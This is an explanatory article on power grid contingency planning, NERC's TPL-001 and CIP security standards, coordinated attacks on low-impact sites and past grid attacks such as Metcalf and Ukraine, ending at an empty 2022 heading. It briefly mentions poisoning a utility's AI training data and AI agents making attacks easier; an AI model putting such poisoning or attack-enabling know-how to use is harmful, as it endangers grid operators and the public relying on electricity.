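# AI agents, coordinated attacks and the limits of power grid contingency planning

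## How power grids are planned to survive failures

Contingency planning is the branch of power engineering that prepares a grid for the failure of its components. Years in advance, engineers simulate the sudden loss of a line, a transformer or a generator, check whether the rest of the network could keep working, and call for new equipment or procedures where it could not. In North America this work is compulsory for the bulk power system, which includes the large generators and the high-voltage network that joins them, but not the local wires that run down a street. Lightning, falling trees, worn insulation and human error frequently disable components, but customers seldom notice because planners designed the grid with those losses in mind.

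Planners prepare the grid to lose one component, sometimes two. They can stop about there because accidents very rarely remove many unrelated components in the same minute. A coordinated attack deliberately affects several facilities at or near the same time, so this reasoning does not cover it. AI systems that carry out long technical tasks on their own have given engineers and security specialists a new reason to ask how rare such attacks will remain.

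### Keeping supply and demand equal

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must supply, second by second, what customers draw plus what the network loses as heat. Frequency shows how closely supply matches demand. It is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. In conventional power stations, heavy turbines and generators spin in step with it. If customers draw more than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and frequency falls across the whole connected network. If supply exceeds demand, the machines speed up and frequency rises.

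When a large generator fails, the other machines release some of their spinning energy in the first few seconds, which slows the fall in frequency but does not stop it. Governors, devices that admit more steam or water when a turbine slows, then raise output at stations across the network, and batteries can respond even faster. This halts the fall but leaves frequency slightly low. Over the following minutes, operators call on reserves, which are spare capacity at plants that were running below their maximum or were ready to start, until supply again equals demand and the reserves are free for the next failure.

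The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for most of the continent. Its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) defines a contingency as "the unexpected failure or outage of a system component", such as a generator, line, circuit breaker or switch. Planners also use the term for the losses they simulate.

When reserves are too small or too slow, the one remaining automatic defence is load shedding, a deliberate blackout of limited size ("load" is engineers' word for demand). Relays that monitor frequency or voltage disconnect blocks of customers when the readings fall too far, so that everybody else keeps their supply. NERC's *Cyber-Informed Transmission Planning* (2023), a white paper on bringing security into grid planning, includes the design of these "safety nets" among a transmission planner's ordinary jobs.

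### When a line goes out

Electricity flows over all the parallel paths between generators and customers, with more of it on the paths that oppose the current less. When a line goes out of service, the power it carried immediately moves to the remaining paths. Operators can redirect the power only by changing which generators run or by switching other parts of the network in or out.

Suppose three identical lines bring power from a region of large power stations to a city, and each can safely carry 400 megawatts (MW). Together they could deliver 1,200 MW, but if one line failed at that flow, each of the other two would have to carry 600 MW, 50% more than its rating. The planner therefore caps the total flow at 800 MW. Each line then carries about 267 MW on a normal day, and if one fails, the other two carry 400 MW each. A third of the lines' total capacity goes unused almost all year so that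 the city keeps its supply when a line fails.

This is the N-1 rule: with N components in service, the grid must keep working after the loss of any single one of them.

After that first loss, two lines carry 400 MW each, and if another failed, the last would have to take 800 MW. Operators therefore turn down the distant power stations and turn up plants nearer the city until the two lines carry a combined 400 MW, so that if either fails, the other can carry it all. Planners call this sequence N-1-1, meaning one loss, an interval for adjustments, then another loss. The interval matters because if both losses happened at once, the last line would carry double its rating before operators could act.

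A protective relay measures current and voltage and triggers a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, usually a short circuit. This takes a fraction of a second and keeps the equipment from burning out. Most sudden line losses happen because relays are working as intended. But an overloaded line also heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree, and some relays respond to a very heavy flow as if it were a fault. Either way, the line disconnects and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then be overloaded too. A cascading failure is a blackout that spreads like this, as each loss overloads or disconnects further components. It can break the network into islands, and whether an island keeps its power then depends mostly on how closely its generation happens to match its demand, and on load shedding, which deliberately disconnects some customers.

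### What the planning standard demands

NERC's standard TPL-001, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, sets the North American rules for this work. The version in force since July 2023 applies to transmission planners and planning coordinators, which in practice are mostly utilities and regional grid operators.

Each planner must assess its own part of the network every year. The studies cover peak demand in the next year or two and again in year five, a period of low demand, and at least one later year. Planners must also vary their assumptions about factors such as demand forecasts, power transfers and generator retirements. If a utility's spare-parts policy could leave it without a large transformer or another major item that takes a year or more to replace, planners must repeat part of the analysis with that item missing.

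To simulate a contingency, such as the loss of a line, the planner must also remove everything that automatic protection would disconnect as a result, without operator action. This includes generators where the voltage drops below what they can ride through and lines where the flow exceeds their relay limits. The study can therefore show the start of a cascade as well as the first overload.

TPL-001 sorts the required cases into categories P0 to P7. In all of them, the grid must remain stable, without cascading or uncontrolled break-up into islands, and equipment must stay within its ratings and voltages within set limits. The categories differ in what the planner may sacrifice to meet these requirements. If a faulty line was a village's only supply, the village loses power, and NERC accepts that in every category except P0. "Non-consequential" load loss is contested. It mostly means disconnecting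 customers who still have a working supply in order to relieve the rest of the grid.

| Category | What the planner simulates | May the plan disconnect other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal operation, no contingency | No |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, circuit, transformer, voltage-support device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | One line section opening without a fault, or one fault on a substation's busbar or inside a breaker | Line opening: as P1. Busbar and breaker faults: no above 300 kilovolts (kV), yes at lower voltages. Bus-tie breakers: yes |
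| P3 | Loss of a generator, adjustments, then loss of another component | No, with the same narrow exception |
| P4 | A fault, and a breaker that sticks when it should open | No above 300 kV, yes at lower voltages. Bus-tie breakers: yes |
| P5 | A fault, and the failure of a protection component that has no backup | No above 300 kV, yes at lower voltages |
| P6 | Loss of a circuit, transformer, voltage-support device or direct-current pole, adjustments, then loss of another | Yes |
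| P7 | Simultaneous loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

P1 is the simplest form of N-1. The narrow exception lets a US planner count on disconnecting up to 75 MW of customers, but only after a public process in which the people affected can see where this would happen, how often to expect it and what the alternatives are. The table omits the standard's column on firm transmission service, which is contracted power delivery that a grid operator promises not to interrupt. That column follows nearly the same pattern as the one on customers.

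P2, P4 and P5 cover single faults that can remove several components. A busbar is the metal conductor inside a substation to which many lines connect, so a fault there takes out all the equipment attached to that section. A bus-tie breaker joins two such sections, and a fault inside it can take out both. In P4, the relay works but the breaker fails to open, so breakers further away must open instead, which also disconnects healthy equipment. In P5, a relay with no backup fails, or its communications link, battery supply or control wiring does. The fault then lasts longer than it should, which strains nearby generators. Texas RE oversees NERC's standards in Texas, and its *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024) puts the duty to fix P5 problems on a separate timetable from the rest of the standard.

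P3 and P6 are the N-1-1 cases. The planner may rely on disconnecting customers when both losses are lines or transformers (P6), but not when the first loss is a generator (P3), apart from the narrow exception. The rule is probably stricter for generators because they are out of service far more often than lines, so a grid with one generator missing is close to its ordinary condition.

NERC's stability requirements are also looser for rarer events. For most P1 losses, the studies use a short circuit on all three phases of the line, the most severe kind. For P4, P5 and P7, they need only use a fault on a single phase. No generating unit may fall out of step with the others after a P1 event. After a P2 to P7 event, a unit may do so as long as the resulting swings disconnect only that unit and equipment attached directly to it.

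If a study of P0 to P7 shows a failure, the planner must adopt a corrective action plan. The plan may call for new lines or transformers, better protection, schemes that automatically trip a generator, or written operating procedures, which cost much less. The planner must review the plan in later annual assessments until the problem is resolved.

Planners must also study extreme events, which go beyond P7. These include the loss of every line in a shared corridor, of a whole substation, or of all the units at a power station, as well as a successful cyberattack. If planners find that such an event would start a cascade, they must evaluate possible remedies, but they do not have to carry any of them out.

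The simultaneous loss of two unrelated components also counts as an extreme event, so a grid built for N-1-1 can't be assumed to withstand N-2. In the three-line example, if two lines fail an hour apart, with adjustments in between, the event is P6. If the two lines share towers and fail together, it is P7. The planner must have a solution for both. If the lines stand on separate towers in separate corridors and fail together, the event is extreme, and the planner isn't required to build anything to withstand it.

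Henry (2026) reported in *August 2026 NERC Update* that TPL-001-6, the successor to the current standard, had passed its final industry ballot on July 23, 2026 and was headed to NERC's board. The new version was developed under NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* and concerns solar, wind and battery plants, which connect to the grid through power electronics instead of large spinning machines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves NERC's standards, set a filing deadline of November 4, 2026.

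### A list of credible events

Planners can't test every combination of failures because there are too many. A grid of 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 possible pairs and 166,167,000 possible triples. At one second per simulation, the singles take about 17 minutes, the pairs nearly six days, and the triples more than five years. Sets of four would take about 1,300 years. These times cover only one forecast of one hour's demand, and planners need several. Real networks also have many more than 1,000 components.

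Planners therefore work from a list of possible failures. NERC defines a reliable grid as one that can withstand the loss of elements "from credible contingencies" without an uncontrolled cascade or damage to equipment, according to *Operating Reliability* (2025) on PS-Wiki, an online reference on power systems. This definition depends on what counts as "credible", but TPL-001 attaches no probability to its categories and sets no cut-off below which planners can ignore an unlikely event. Instead, planners choose the events in each category that they expect to have the more severe effects, record their reasons in writing, and consult neighbouring planners to avoid missing failures just outside their own area.

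Engineers have good reasons for working this way. Most of the half-million pairs matter little. Two lines a thousand miles apart, for example, hardly affect each other, so losing both is little worse than losing each separately. An engineer who knows the network can find the pairs that matter without simulating the rest, and faster computers have made wide screening of pairs much more practical. But computers can't decide which triples are likely enough to justify a new transmission line costing hundreds of millions of dollars. People have to make that judgement, and they base it on a record made up overwhelmingly of equipment failures, weather and mistakes.

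NERC wrote in its 2023 white paper that planners routinely study the loss of one line, several components at one substation, one entire substation or one power station. They do not generally study the loss of several entire substations or power stations at once. The bulk power system can withstand the loss of "one or two elements at any time", but engineers have not designed it for outages of many assets with no electrical link between them.

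### Independence and shared causes

Planning for only one or two losses is reasonable if failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. If two circuits are each out of service 1% of the time and fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. Few customers would want to pay for a third circuit to prevent that.

Now add a shared cause that removes both circuits at once, 0.1% of the time. Write *q* for the chance that a circuit is out for reasons of its own and *c* for the chance that the shared cause is at work. Both circuits are out whenever the shared cause is present, and otherwise only when their separate troubles happen to overlap:

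P(both out) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*² = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 0.11% of the time, or nearly ten hours a year, which is eleven times the figure for independent failures. The shared cause accounts for almost all of that time.

An engineer would see little warning in the circuits' individual records, because each circuit is now out about 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, a change that could easily be put down to a bad winter. The gap also widens as the number of components grows. Three independent circuits with the same 1% outage rate would all be out together for about 30 seconds a year. If the shared cause affects all three, the figure is again close to nine hours, roughly a thousand times higher. Each extra circuit makes it a hundred times less likely that all of them will be out independently at the same time, but gives no protection against a cause that removes every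 circuit together.

In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a cause. The standards already cover some of these failures. Category P7 covers the loss of two circuits on shared towers, since one lightning strike or tower collapse can take out both. NERC exempts circuits that share towers for a mile or less, where the exposure is small. The list of extreme events includes wider causes, such as the loss of a gas pipeline that feeds many power stations, the loss of a body of water that cools them, wildfires and hurricanes. Extreme temperature now has its own standard, TPL-008-1. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) records that in June 2023 FERC ordered NERC to close a gap in long-term planning for severe heat and cold, using test cases based on major past events or on weather projections. FERC approved the resulting standard, and Texas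 RE (2025) gave April 1, 2026 as its effective date.

Additions like these tend to follow experience, so new shared causes of failure can arise before they are on the list. For example, NERC (2026) recorded repeated sudden losses of data centre demand since 2022 that planning studies had not predicted. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that the loss on July 22, 2026, at about 3.8 gigawatts, was the largest in the history of the grid operator PJM.

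Nearly all the shared causes of failure in the planning standards have a location. A planner can draw the tower, corridor, pipeline or storm path on a map and see which components lie inside. An exception on the extreme-event list is the shutdown of several nuclear plants, perhaps a thousand miles apart, because they have a similar design and so may have the same defect. Software at distant sites can also fail because of a shared defect.

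### Operational technology and AI agents

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. On a grid, it includes digital relays in substations, controllers in power stations and wind farms, and the control-room systems operators use to read measurements and open breakers many miles away. A fault in OT can switch off a line, unlike a fault in ordinary information technology such as email or billing. OT also creates shared causes of failure that a map of the network doesn't show, because utilities in different regions may buy the same device, with the same flaw, from the same manufacturer. According to NERC, different flaws in different OT systems are unlikely to cause trouble at many sites at once, but a flaw common to many sites could. A faulty update from a manufacturer would also be a common-cause failure, even with no attacker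 involved.

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal set by a person, using software tools over many steps and choosing each step based on earlier results. The same general-purpose agent might run contingency studies for a planner, look for flaws for a utility's security team, or work for an intruder, and whoever runs it can start many copies at once for the price of the computing. It can affect a grid only through computers, including OT, or through people who act on its output. In the arithmetic above, it could affect *c*, the chance that something removes many components together. Planners can estimate *c* for tower failures and storms from decades of outage records. For deliberate attacks, *c* depends on how many people want to carry one out and how much skill and labour the attempt would take, and old outage records contain very little about either.

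## How reliability rules treat deliberate attacks

NERC deals with attacks in two sets of standards. The TPL series, which includes TPL-001, lists the losses that planners must prepare for. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) series sets out how companies must guard their sites and computers. Planning engineers work with the TPL standards and security teams with the CIP standards, and NERC wrote in 2023 that the two groups barely collaborate at many companies. An attack on many sites at once concerns both groups, but until recently NERC had written both sets of standards almost entirely around the loss of one or two things at a time.

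### Cyberattacks in TPL-001

NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, the version now in force, lists cyberattacks only under extreme events, as one possible cause of losing two generating stations. Planners therefore do not have to fix the problems they find when they study such an attack, even if it would cause cascading outages.

There is a reasonable case for giving so little detail. In a simulation, losing two power stations reduces supply by the same amount whether a storm or an intruder tripped them offline. *Grid Reliability During Abnormal Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid specialists, makes this point. It says engineers can turn many complicated events, including cyberattacks, into simple planning contingencies. For example, a car crashing into a substation can be treated as the loss of some equipment. The slides add that planners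 have to weigh preparing for every eventuality against the cost.

But the planner still needs to know which equipment to remove from the model. Geography mostly determines this for a car crash or a hurricane, but not for a cyberattack, and NERC conceded in 2023 that TPL-001 doesn't define a standard way to simulate one. Two planners could therefore study quite different pairs of stations and both comply, and that entry doesn't require either of them to study three. NERC attributed the gap to the newness of cyber threats to operational technology, the industry's habit of planning for weather and similar hazards, and the lack of a shared method that could justify spending money in response to the results.

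### CIP-014 and the loss of one substation

Physical attacks have their own standard, CIP-014, which NERC wrote after gunfire damaged the Metcalf substation in California in 2013. Owners of the larger transmission substations must study what would happen if each one went out of service, and a party with no ties to the owner checks the study. If the loss of a substation could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading, the owner must assess the threats to that site and adopt a plan to protect it.

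CIP-014 requires owners to act on a bad result, which TPL-001 does not do for extreme events. The owner must guard the site, with barriers and cameras for example, but does not have to build anything that would help the grid manage without it. A utility could reinforce the network until it could withstand the loss of the substation, which would also remove the need for a security plan, but that costs far more than guarding the site.

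CIP-014 is weak against coordinated attacks because owners study each substation separately. It requires no protection plan for a substation the grid can safely lose, even if losing several such substations together would severely disrupt the grid.

In December 2022 FERC told NERC to examine whether CIP-014 was adequate, and whether every transmission substation and primary control centre should have some minimum physical protection. NERC has since worked on a replacement, and its draft *CIP-014-4 Implementation Plan* (2025) would give owners 24 months to write their criteria and methods, carry out assessments and hire outside reviewers.

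### High, medium and low impact

The CIP rules for computers begin by sorting them. Under the early versions, each company used its own method to decide which systems were critical, and the rest escaped the rules entirely. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) describes how version 5 replaced this with one set of criteria for everybody, and with basic protection for every system whose failure or misuse could disturb the bulk power system within 15 minutes. This brought millions of devices under the rules. NERC didn't think companies could protect them all equally, so it created three ratings:

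- High impact covers systems in the control centres that direct large parts of the grid.
- Medium impact covers systems in smaller control centres and at the more important field sites, such as substations on the 500 kV backbone and the largest power stations.
- Low impact covers every other system within the scope of the rules.

Each system is rated separately, so systems at the same site can have different ratings. In one substation, a relay on a 500 kV line may be rated medium while a relay on a 100 kV line is rated low. In a power station, a control system that could trip 1,500 MW or more is rated medium, because 1,500 MW is roughly the reserve that an average grid operator holds for sudden losses. A controller for a single 20 MW generator at the same station is rated low.

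The 1,500 MW threshold had a useful side effect. Some power stations ran two 800 MW units from one control network, so a single fault or intrusion might have stopped both. Once companies saw that these shared networks fell in the medium tier, many removed this shared cause of failure by splitting the networks so that trouble in one unit could no longer reach the other.

Companies must meet requirements for each medium- and high-impact system and, for some tasks such as security patching, for each device. For low-impact systems they need only a plan for each site, covering staff awareness, physical and electronic access, incident response, and the laptops and memory sticks that technicians carry in. NERC defended the lighter treatment by arguing that "a focus on everything is a focus on nothing", which is hard to dispute when there are millions of devices to look after.

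Low-impact systems pose a larger problem when someone can reach many of them at once. NERC's board considered this problem in February 2021, two months after the discovery that intruders had compromised SolarWinds Orion, a network management product widely used in government and industry. The board withdrew a proposal that could have let more control centres count as low-impact and ordered a review of the whole category.

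The reviewers, drawn from NERC, FERC and the industry, concluded that the ratings were right for each system individually. The grid keeps running when lightning trips a line or a worn bearing stops a generator, and it does the same when software causes the loss. This reasoning applies the N-1 rule to computers. But the reviewers also found that a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems could have a medium or high combined impact, and might affect an entire interconnection, one of the few very large networks within which all the generators turn in step.

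A control centre is rated high impact because whoever runs it can operate many sites. An intruder with access to many low-impact sites would have a similar reach without entering a control centre, but NERC's criteria don't account for this. The sites could also belong to a dozen companies that had each rated their own systems correctly. The reviewers' definition of a coordinated attack covers this case because it applies regardless of who owns the systems.

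The reviewers proposed adding three requirements for low-impact sites that outsiders can reach over a network, rather than moving systems into higher tiers. These became the basis of CIP-003-11. For some other gaps, the reviewers preferred voluntary guidance. For example, checking the security of every product bought for a low-impact site would have been expensive, and they first wanted to see how well such checks worked for the higher tiers.

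When FERC approved an earlier change to the rules in 2023, its chairman, Willie Phillips, said that the "vast majority" of bulk power assets were low-impact and that he expected their number to grow.

### What planners study and what they leave out

In 2023 NERC compared the events that planners ordinarily simulate with those a coordinated attack might cause. The table below condenses the result.

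| Part of the grid | Planners generally study | Planners generally do not study |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Trouble with one line or device, with several components at one substation, with an automatic protection scheme, or with one whole substation | Several whole substations; a transmission control centre in an intruder's hands |
| Generation | Trouble with one generator, with several components at one power station, or with one whole power station | Several power stations; a generation control centre in an intruder's hands |
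| Distribution | Trouble at one point where the high-voltage network feeds a local one | Several such points; many small generators or flexible customers under central control |

NERC marked all six entries in the right-hand column as open to coordinated attack, then checked whether existing security rules covered them. It found no gap for the two kinds of control centre, which are rated medium or high and so get the full set of protections for those ratings, but it found gaps for the other four entries. The events that planners don't simulate and that security rules cover least are therefore all ones in which many modest sites fail together.

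The entry on power stations seems to conflict with TPL-001, which lists the loss of two stations as an extreme event. NERC explains that, outside that list, planners generally do not consider an attack on several assets or several owners. A planner may well have simulated the loss of two stations to a hurricane, but it is much less likely that anyone has simulated the loss of a set of stations in different states that happen to use the same control software.

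NERC also argued that planners should study cyber contingencies that could lead to corrective action plans. This proposal would change TPL-001 itself, but so far regulators have changed the security rules instead.

### CIP-003-11 and Order No. 918

CIP-003, the standard that contains the requirements for low-impact systems, has been revised several times in quick succession. The *CMEP Monthly Update Letter April 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that oversee NERC's standards, gave April 1, 2026 as the effective date of CIP-003-9. That version covers equipment suppliers who connect to low-impact sites from outside. Companies must be able to detect malicious traffic on those connections and shut the connections off.

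The next important step was CIP-003-11, which NERC submitted in December 2024 and FERC approved on March 19, 2026. In FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), the commission gave the risk of a coordinated attack on low-impact systems as the reason for the change. The standard adds three kinds of control:

- Companies must authenticate remote users, which means confirming who they are before letting them in.
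- They must protect passwords and other login information while it travels over a network.
- They must detect malicious communications to or between low-impact sites. Under CIP-003-9 this covers only suppliers' connections, and CIP-003-11 extends it to everyone's.

All three affect the chance that one intruder reaches many sites. Authentication makes each site harder to enter, and detection makes it harder to move between sites unseen. Neither changes what the grid could withstand if an attack succeeded.

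The cost is small by the industry's standards. FERC estimated that paperwork would cost the 1,673 US companies and other bodies subject to the CIP standards about $25 million over three years, or $14,938 each. It expected the 406 smallest to spend about $19,000 more each to put the controls in place. It gave no matching figure for the larger companies, which could pay much more for new technology. Even so, security controls cost little compared with new transmission lines, which helps explain why regulators have turned to them first.

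Everyone who commented on the proposal agreed that coordinated attacks through remote access to many low-impact systems are a risk to the whole grid. NERC and six trade associations wanted FERC to approve the standard as written. Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, thought it was too weak.

Haddad objected that the standard would require companies to detect an intruder but not to respond in any particular way. He cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, and the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline as evidence that intruders stay and spread when companies detect them but don't respond. He asked FERC to send the standard back to NERC for response requirements and a faster timetable. He also asked for regional security centres and support for small utilities, which often can't afford their own specialists.

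Ravnitzky worried about lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised system to reach others, perhaps in a higher tier. He wanted deadlines for responding to incidents and mandatory separation of networks, or equivalent protection. He also asked for a study that would map plausible attack paths from compromised low-impact systems to effects on the grid.

FERC turned down these requests. It pointed out that companies must already have incident response plans for low-impact systems, and that NERC was going to write better guidance on those plans. It expected the new controls to help with lateral movement. It accepted NERC's argument that another study would duplicate work already under way, and it ruled that Haddad's idea of a federal task force for small utilities was outside the scope of the proceeding.

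Haddad goes too far in calling the standard "detection-only", because companies must keep response plans. But he and Ravnitzky were right that CIP-003-11 sets no general deadline for acting on an alarm. FERC more or less acknowledged this when it encouraged NERC to recommend response times in its guidance, which companies don't have to follow.

The timetable is a bigger problem than either of them suggested. *The Lighthouse*, a ReliabilityFirst compliance column (Folkerth, 2026), gives July 1, 2029 as the date CIP-003-11 takes effect. By March 2026, CIP-003 had three approved versions at once, which companies have to work through in order. The middle one, CIP-003-10, belongs to a group of 11 standards revised to allow for virtualization, the practice of running several software-based computers on one physical machine. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) gives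 July 1, 2028 as the start date for that group.

In a June 2024 draft of the CIP-003-11 implementation plan, NERC explained why companies would get 36 months to comply. They would have to rewrite policies, hire and train staff, rearrange networks and buy equipment, all soon after doing similar work for CIP-003-9. The final *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) also gave companies until April 1, 2029 to implement one control if the rest of the standard took effect sooner, but FERC approved the standard too late for this provision to matter.

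These are fair reasons, especially for a small rural utility. Even so, nearly seven years will have passed between October 2022, when the review recommended the three controls, and the day companies must have them. The review came out a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FERC noticed that the threat had changed since then, and it had asked for comments on whether NERC should study newer threats to low-impact systems. In the end it relied on a document NERC had published two months before the order.

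### The CIP Roadmap

That document was NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), which assessed whether the CIP standards still provide enough basic protection. Its main finding is that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now lies outside the medium and high tiers. The share inside those tiers is still shrinking as many smaller solar, wind and battery plants replace large power stations. Nearly all the new plants may allow remote access, often by outside firms that run or maintain them and are not registered with NERC. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the grid was changing faster than "the scope and cadence of standards development".

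When NERC designed the three tiers, the strictest protections covered a larger part of the grid than they do now. If generating capacity moves from one big station to 20 small plants, losing any one plant is less serious, which makes N-1 easier to meet. But each small plant gets the lighter protection or falls outside the CIP standards altogether, and one supplier may have remote access to all of them.

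NERC staff listed 34 security risks, surveyed the industry about them and cut the list to 22 for full assessment. They scored each risk for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protections. Supply chain compromise ranked first, followed by physical attacks, then phishing and other forms of deception. Insufficient security at low-impact sites ranked twelfth. *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation (Buchanan, 2026), reported that the survey drew 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue with the number of risks.

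NERC cautioned that the scores are based on judgement and are better read as high, medium or low than as an exact ranking. It did not simulate how the grid would respond to any of these risks. The Roadmap therefore does not fully replace the study Ravnitzky had asked for, which would have traced an attack path to its physical effect.

The Roadmap's most concrete proposal is to require multi-factor authentication for remote users of low-impact systems, meaning a second proof of identity on top of a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. CIP-003-11 lists it only as a suggestion, so a company can comply with passwords alone. NERC also wants to encrypt more of the traffic that crosses telephone and internet companies' networks, and to speed up its rules on cloud services. Later it plans to look at basic security practices across all systems, including keeping equipment lists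 up to date and promptly fixing known flaws. It also plans to decide what protection to require at the smaller solar, wind and battery plants that have only recently had to register and still fall outside the CIP standards.

The Roadmap gives no dates for any of this. According to Buchanan, the team working on multi-factor authentication first met on May 8, 2026, and its task is to write the request that starts a standards project. CIP-003-11 will have taken about six years from the start of its project to its effective date. At the same pace, low-impact sites would have to use multi-factor authentication starting in about 2032.

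The Roadmap covers AI only briefly, although NERC had named it as one of the emerging risks the exercise would consider. It treats AI as a technology utilities are adopting, mostly through cloud services for data analysis and security, and as something an attacker might target. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes such an attack as the poisoning of training data, which could lead a utility's AI system to make bad decisions about the grid. This risk ranked 21st of 22, ahead only of slow regulation, and the list has no entry for attackers who use AI.

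One could defend the omission because an attacker's AI agent would matter only by making other entries on the list easier or more common. It is not a separate way into a power station, as a stolen password is. NERC's method can account for that effect, since one of the four factors behind each likelihood score is how hard the attack would be, including the skill required. If agents can supply the skill, the likelihood scores rise for many of the 22 risks at once.

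But two of the other three factors depend on what has already happened. Staff gave a risk a high score on one if similar incidents had occurred, and on the other if known attackers were already using the techniques involved. The fourth factor was how exposed the equipment is. All four counted equally, so a new kind of attack scores low on half of the test, however feasible it has become. NERC also did this work in 2025, with a survey that closed that July. The ranking is a fair guide to what had worried the industry up to then, but weak evidence of how much AI agents will change the risks.

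### The European network code

The European Union, by contrast, starts with the whole system and works down. Under its network code on cybersecurity for electricity, a regulation in force since June 2024, the European associations of transmission and distribution operators must assess every three years how cyberattacks could disrupt flows of electricity between countries. Regional, national and company assessments feed into the same process.

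National authorities then rate each company using an index of how far an attack on it could disturb cross-border flows, whereas NERC's criteria rate individual systems. "High-impact" companies must adopt a minimum set of controls, and those in the more serious "critical-impact" category must also adopt advanced ones. Companies below both thresholds have no mandatory controls under the code, though other EU law may apply to them. In North America, even systems rated low-impact must have some protection, but the CIP standards also leave out many smaller facilities, including the newly registered solar, wind and battery plants.

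Europe could use its Union-wide assessment to study what would happen if many small sites failed together, which NERC's ratings do not cover. The results may not change much for the small sites themselves, because the thresholds still apply to one company at a time. Like the CIP standards, the European code leads to better computer security but not to additional lines or transformers.

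## What past attacks on power systems did

Very few attacks on power systems are publicly known to have had a physical effect. The table lists the main ones. Gunfire caused the damage in both American cases, and intruders worked through computers in the others.

| Attack | What it hit | Electricity supply lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | One large substation | No blackout | 27 days of repairs |
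| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional distribution companies | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | One transmission substation | About 200 MW in and around Kyiv | Just over an hour |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | One unnamed organisation | An outage of unpublished size | Unpublished |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Two substations | About 45,000 customers | Up to four days |
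| Poland, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms, two heat-and-power plants | No blackout | One turbine stopped briefly |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small generator | No customers | Reportedly four days |

Companies and governments rarely publicise intrusions, so the list is better evidence of what attackers have managed to do than of how often they try.

### Metcalf, 2013

In the early hours of April 16, 2013, one or more gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. The substation belongs to the utility PG&E and helps supply Silicon Valley. Rebecca Smith reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014 that grid operators avoided a blackout by rerouting power around the site and asking nearby power stations to generate more. Repairs took 27 days.

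In planning terms, this attack was the loss of a whole substation, an extreme event that nobody was required to build the grid to withstand. The grid survived, and operators could still see and control the rest of the network. The transformers didn't fail independently, but they were all on one site, and planners already study the loss of an entire site.

Operators adjusted quickly, but repairs were slow, and the region had less spare capacity than usual for almost four weeks. California's mild April weather probably made this easier to manage.

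Nobody has established who carried out the shooting. Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman at the time, called it the most significant act of domestic terrorism against the US grid. The FBI said it had found no sign of terrorism, and in 2015 an official at the Department of Homeland Security said there was some indication that an insider was involved.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut off power to customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies within about half an hour, causing the first blackout publicly traced to a cyberattack. A team from several US agencies went to Ukraine to investigate. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published the findings in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which reports that about 225,000 customers were affected. The team could not examine the technical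 evidence directly and relied mainly on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, whose accounts agreed. Three of the six had found intruders in their systems, but their operations were not affected.

Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) studied the same event in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training body, and NERC's information-sharing centre. One of the companies reported losing 30 substations. Control rooms could no longer operate the equipment, so staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Everyone had power again within six hours. The control systems took much longer to recover, and ICS-CERT found the companies still working under constraints two months later.

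The 2015 attack violated all the planning assumptions relevant here. Dozens of substations at separate companies failed from a single cause, far more than any planner would have studied together, and the operators lost the use of their controls. But the blackout did not spread, and the high-voltage network kept running, so crews could reconnect customers to a live supply.

A second attack, on December 17, 2016, disabled a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, put the loss at about 200 MW, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's demand at that time of night. Staff again restored supply by hand, this time in little more than an hour. A planner would find this event far less unusual than the first, because only one substation failed and the failure did not cascade, though some customers lost power.

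The short outage may understate how dangerous the attack was. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the intruders wanted to do lasting damage to equipment but failed because of mistakes in their software. He inferred this from the software they left behind, and nobody outside the group can confirm what they intended. If he is right, power was restored in about an hour partly because of luck.

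Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the 2015 attack within days, but ICS-CERT did not name an attacker. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking campaigns that included both blackouts. Security companies call the group Sandworm. The charges have not led to a trial, but they are the most detailed official attribution of any attack in the table.

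### Ukraine at war, 2022

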